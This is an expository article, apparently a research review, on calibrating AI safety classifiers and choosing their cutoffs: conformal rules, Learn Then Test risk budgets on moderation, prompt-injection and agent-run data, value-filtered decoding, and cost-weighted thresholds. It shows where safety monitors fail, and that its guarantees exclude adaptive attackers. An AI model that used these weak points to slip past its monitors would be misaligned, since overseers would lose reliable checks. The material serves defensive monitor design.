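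Ties also explain GPT-4o's low detection rate. The rule could not split a group of emails with the same score, so it had to use a much stricter cutoff. When Bista and colleagues averaged the scores from three GPT-4o runs with some randomness, the number of distinct scores rose to 105. The conformal cutoff then caught 73.2% of harmful emails and flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones.

### Spending a risk budget

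*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, from October 2026, limits a different error. System One models return a score for a decision instead of writing text. The study considers systems that must act on every item without a human reviewer. It covers six data sets: two of prompts to moderate (WildGuardMix and Aegis), one of prompt injections (S-Labs), one of recorded AI agent runs (ATBench), and two in which the system discards irrelevant documents.

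For the safety tasks, the risk budget is the largest acceptable share of harmful items among those the system allows. The system spends this budget by allowing as many items as it can without exceeding that share. Anything else it blocks, including doubtful items. The study compares three ways to choose the cutoff:

- The naive rule sets the cutoff equal to the budget, so a 15% budget allows every item with a score below 0.15.
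- The empirical rule picks the most permissive cutoff that stays within the budget on the calibration data.
- Learn Then Test also requires statistical evidence that the true share is within the budget.

Learn Then Test tries cutoffs in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. At each one, it counts the allowed calibration items and the harmful ones among them, then calculates the probability of seeing that few harmful items or fewer if the true harmful share equaled the budget. If this probability is at most 10%, it certifies the cutoff and tries the next. It stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive certified cutoff. With a 15% budget and 60 allowed items, it certifies a cutoff only if at most five of the items (8.3%) are harmful, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

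The next table covers 47 pairs of model and data set, each at six budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. Excess is in percentage points.

| Rule | Settings with any items allowed | Over budget on test data | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

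The empirical rule goes over budget about half the time because it picks a cutoff that only just meets the budget on the calibration data. Learn Then Test guarantees that at most 10% of attempts will produce a cutoff whose true risk is too high. Attempts that produce no cutoff count as successes, so the failure rate to compare with that limit is 12 of 282, or 4.3%. This is consistent with the guarantee, although the settings share data and the test results contain sampling error.

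The drawback of this reliability is that Learn Then Test certified no cutoff in 129 settings, in which case the system blocks everything. With a 5% budget, it needs at least 45 allowed calibration items if none are harmful, or 77 if one is. A single harmful item among the 45 lowest scores can therefore end the procedure before it reaches a cutoff that would have passed.

### Calibration and decisions on ATBench

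ATBench tests whether a model can distinguish safe agent runs from unsafe ones. The study used 250 runs for calibration and 250 for testing, and 47.6% of the test runs were unsafe. The table shows results for a 15% budget. "Ranking" is the probability that a random unsafe run scores higher than a random safe one. "Unsafe share" is the share of allowed runs that were unsafe.

| Model | ECE | Ranking | Safe runs allowed, naive | Unsafe share, naive | Safe runs allowed, Learn Then Test | Unsafe share, Learn Then Test |
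|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, fine-tuned | 0.059 | 0.938 | 71.0% | 5.1% | 89.3% | 14.6% |
| Jev | 0.076 | 0.768 | 3.1% | 33.3% | none | – |
| Span-01 | 0.101 | 0.779 | 12.2% | 27.3% | none | – |
| PCA-Ridge | 0.151 | 0.882 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.230 | 0.842 | 26.0% | 5.6% | 55.7% | 12.0% |
| Kev, original | 0.255 | 0.457 | none | – | none | – |
| Solar-Decide | 0.274 | 0.688 | 61.1% | 28.6% | none | – |

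The best-calibrated model also gave the best decisions, but the other models' decisions did not follow the order of their calibration. Jev had the second-lowest ECE but no certified cutoff, while GPT-6-Luna had three times Jev's ECE and allowed more than half of the safe runs. The three models with certified cutoffs were those that ranked the runs best. Similarly, on StackOverflow, one of the document tasks, the original Kev had a lower ECE than the fine-tuned version (0.051 against 0.160), but only the fine-tuned version had a certified cutoff at this budget.

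Some of these percentages are based on very few runs. Jev's naive cutoff allowed only six runs, two of which were unsafe. Stricter budgets left fewer usable cutoffs on ATBench. At 10%, Learn Then Test certified a cutoff for PCA-Ridge, a simple classifier trained on the benchmark, and one for the fine-tuned Kev. PCA-Ridge's cutoff allowed 63.4% of safe runs, while Kev's allowed only 13.0%. At 5%, only PCA-Ridge had a certified cutoff, and it allowed 39.7% of safe runs.

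The right budget also depends on what share of runs are unsafe. The fine-tuned Kev's cutoff allowed 20 of the 119 unsafe test runs. If only 1% of runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.2% of the allowed runs would be unsafe. A 15% budget would be pointless in that case, because a system that allowed everything would meet it. The study's guarantee assumes that calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution, and it does not cover attackers who adapt to the system.

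### Limiting unnecessary changes to safe answers

A cutoff can also control when a system intervenes while a model is writing an answer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that replaces risky tokens instead of refusing. It uses a value, V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the original model continues from the current point. ProbGuard estimates the opposite probability, that the answer will be unsafe.

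At each step, the model draws a token. If V with that token is at least a threshold c, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it draws more candidates and keeps the first that passes. If all 40 candidates fail, it uses the one with the highest V.

An intervention is unnecessary if the original answer would have been safe. For a prompt with a probability p of a safe answer, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

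P(V ever falls below c, given a safe answer) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

They then average this over prompts. The proof uses the ratio of the current odds of an unsafe ending to the starting odds. Among answers that end safely, this ratio's expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The ratio starts at 1, so its chance of ever reaching L is at most 1/L by Ville's inequality. With p = 0.9, the odds of an unsafe ending start at 1/9. They must rise ninefold, to 1, for V to fall to 0.5, so at most 1/9 of safe answers reach that value.

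Counting answers gives the same limit. Of 1,000 answers to this prompt, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. When V is below 0.5, the answer has at least an even chance of ending up unsafe, so at least half of the interventions affect unsafe answers. Since there are only 100 unsafe answers, there can be at most 200 interventions, and at most 100 of them affect safe answers, which is 11% of the 900. With c = 0.2, the limit is 2.8%.

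This argument works only with the true V, so the probabilities must be calibrated. Einbinder and colleagues estimated V with a small network that reads the language model's internal state, and its ECE ranged from 0.127 to 0.204 across data sets and parts of the answer. They therefore set c with conformal risk control instead. They collected safe answers from the original model and recorded the lowest estimated V in each. On the HH-RLHF data set, about 860 of 1,000 calibration answers were safe, so a 5% limit allows the lowest V to fall below c in about 42 of them. This guarantee holds however badly calibrated the estimates are. Rescaling V with another kappa would change c but none of the interventions.

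Einbinder and colleagues report that the measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely tracked the chosen limit. The table shows the other results on HH-RLHF. A language model judged whether the answers were harmless and helpful. Without intervention, it judged 84% to be harmless.

| Limit on unnecessary interventions | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
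| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% |

At the 5% limit, the method changed 16.8% of answers but didn't make them measurably safer. If it changed no more than 5% of the safe answers, it must have changed about four in five of the unsafe ones, and most of those apparently remained unsafe. A low threshold explains this, because a replacement token only has to reach c. Clear improvements required a limit of 25% or more, which lets the method change a quarter of the answers that were already safe. The competing methods changed every answer.

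The same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the answers for training, calibration and testing. Its labels matched the researchers' on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280. The guarantee therefore applies to answers the model labels safe, and the model's labelling errors carry over into the guarantee.

### Decisions that need a probability

A limit on false positives doesn't reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad and 2% of emails are harmful. At Bista and colleagues' error rates for GPT-4o, the conformal cutoff would miss 87 of the 200 harmful emails in every 10,000 and raise about 10 false alarms, which together are as bad as about 1,750 false alarms. The ordinary cutoff breaks the 1% limit, but it would miss only 23 harmful emails and raise 147 false alarms, which together are as bad as about 600.

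A budget for the average risk has a similar weakness. If 90 allowed items each have a 1% risk and ten each have a 60% risk, the average is 6.9%, well within a 15% budget. But the expected loss from allowing one of the ten is 20 × 0.6 = 12, compared with 0.4 from blocking it.

With a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the cutoff on the probability of harm is 1/21, or about 0.048, just as it was 1/11 with a ratio of 10 to 1. This rule works only if the probabilities near 0.048 are accurate. Suppose the true risk is sigmoid(0.5 × r), where r is now a harm score, but the operator uses a kappa other than 0.5. The last column gives the cost ratio for which the resulting cutoff would be right.

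| kappa used | Blocks scores above | True risk at that score | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −12.0 | 0.002 | 400 |
| 0.5 | −6.0 | 0.048 | 20 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.32 | 2.1 |

The implied ratio is 20^(true kappa / kappa used). An operator who uses double the correct sharpness acts as if a miss were about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times. This operator allows an item with a score of −4 because its stated risk is 0.018, but its true risk is 0.119. Allowing 1,000 such items does as much harm as about 2,400 false alarms, while blocking them would cause about 880.

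The October study's naive rule with a 5% budget is almost the same as a cutoff of 1/21, so it provides a real example. On the Aegis prompts, GPT-6-Luna gave 298 prompts a risk below 0.05, but 120 of them (40%) were harmful according to the labels. If allowing a harmful prompt is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, allowing all 298 gives a total loss of 2,400, while blocking them all gives 178. Some Aegis labels are disputed, but more than 100 of the 120 harmful labels would have to be wrong to bring the rate down to 5%. Across all data sets, the naive rule exceeded the 5% budget in 23 of the 34 cases where it allowed anything.

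An operator who has fixed how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still choose a cutoff without probabilities. The operator tries many cutoffs on labelled data, weights the two kinds of error accordingly, and keeps the cutoff with the lowest total. The data must have the same share of harmful cases as the traffic, or the operator must reweight it. Hu also needed only error rates to rank models, and the rankings changed with the weight given to a miss.

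Probabilities become more useful when the severity of a miss relative to a false alarm varies from item to item. A miss might be 20 times as bad as a false alarm when an agent drafts an email, and 200 times as bad when it transfers money. The right cutoffs are then 1/21 and 1/201. One calibrated curve works for both, and for any other ratio the operator needs later. But the curve has to be accurate at very low risks, where labels provide little information. Of 1,000 labelled items with a true risk of 1/201, only about five would be harmful, and chance could easily make that two or eight.
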